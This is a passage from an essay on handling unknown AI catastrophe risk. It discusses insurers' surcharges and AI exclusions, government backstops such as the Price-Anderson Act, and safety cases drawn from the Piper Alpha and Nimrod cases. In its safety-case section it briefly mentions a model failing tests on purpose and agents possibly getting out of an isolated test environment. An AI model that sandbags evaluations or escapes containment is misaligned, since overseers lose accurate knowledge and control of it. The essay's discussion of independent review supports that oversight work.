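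How the experts disagree also matters. In a 2011 experiment with American insurers, Laure Cabantous, Kunreuther and two colleagues compared experts who all gave the same range with experts who each gave a different exact figure. In both cases, the insurers charged more than when the experts agreed on a single probability. For floods and hurricanes, they tended to charge more when the experts contradicted one another than when they shared a range, but for house fires they charged less. Perhaps the insurers trusted their own knowledge of house fires enough to decide which expert was right. For AI catastrophe, the experts contradict one another and also give wide ranges.

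Underwriters in effect replace the missing probability with a surcharge. This works when the surcharge is likely to cover the error, but a factor of 1.77 is too small when estimates differ by a factor of 9,900. Insurers also rely on their customers' losses being mostly independent. One house fire doesn't make a fire in another city more likely, but thousands of companies may use the same AI model and suffer from the same fault on the same day.

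Some insurers have therefore sought to exclude AI-related claims. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to do so in certain policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion yet. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the paper that the industry could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not an AI failure that caused 10,000 losses at once. Insurers can exclude a risk without estimating its probability, but this leaves the risk with customers, who probably know even less about it.

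Governments sometimes cover risks that insurers won't. In the 1950s, American insurers would offer each nuclear power plant only $60 million of liability cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added up to $500 million in government cover and limited the total that victims of an accident could claim. This let the industry grow before anyone knew its accident rate, but it also moved part of the risk to taxpayers and people living near the plants.

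Insurance premiums would not reflect the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim. An insurer setting an AI company's premium has a reason to consider cyberattacks and faulty medical advice, but no commercial reason to care whether the chance that everyone dies is 0.01% or 10%.

### Safety cases

Regulators in several dangerous industries ask for a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. British offshore oil companies have had to write safety cases since the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

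A safety case starts with a claim, such as that a new AI model can't help an amateur make a biological weapon. It breaks this into smaller claims, for instance that the model fails certain laboratory-planning tests, that it isn't failing them on purpose, and that nobody could give it the missing skills after release, and gives evidence for each. A reviewer who doubts the conclusion can look for the weakest step, which is impossible with a bare figure of 10%. A safety case for OpenAI's hacking test in July 2026 would have had to include the claim that the agents couldn't get out of their isolated environment, and a sceptical reviewer might have asked what evidence supported it.

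*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers of the most advanced models be able to explain why their models are safe enough to develop, which includes training, and to deploy. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training continues. If training itself is dangerous, a safety case made just before release would come too late.

A safety case replaces a missing probability with an argument, but someone must still decide how much risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* treats "safe enough" as meaning that a system doesn't pose an unacceptable risk. Two reviewers could agree on every step of an argument, and know which doubt remains, but still disagree about whether that doubt is acceptable when everyone's life is at stake.

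Companies can also write a safety case merely to satisfy a rule. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who wrote it had missed the key dangers and left more than 40% of the hazards they listed unresolved. They had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for over thirty years.

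Haddon-Cave's findings are a good reason to have someone other than the developer look for flaws in the argument. That reviewer would need access to the developer's evidence, enough expertise to notice what is missing and the legal power to refuse approval. The FAA had that power over the MAX, but it approved the aircraft without fully understanding MCAS.
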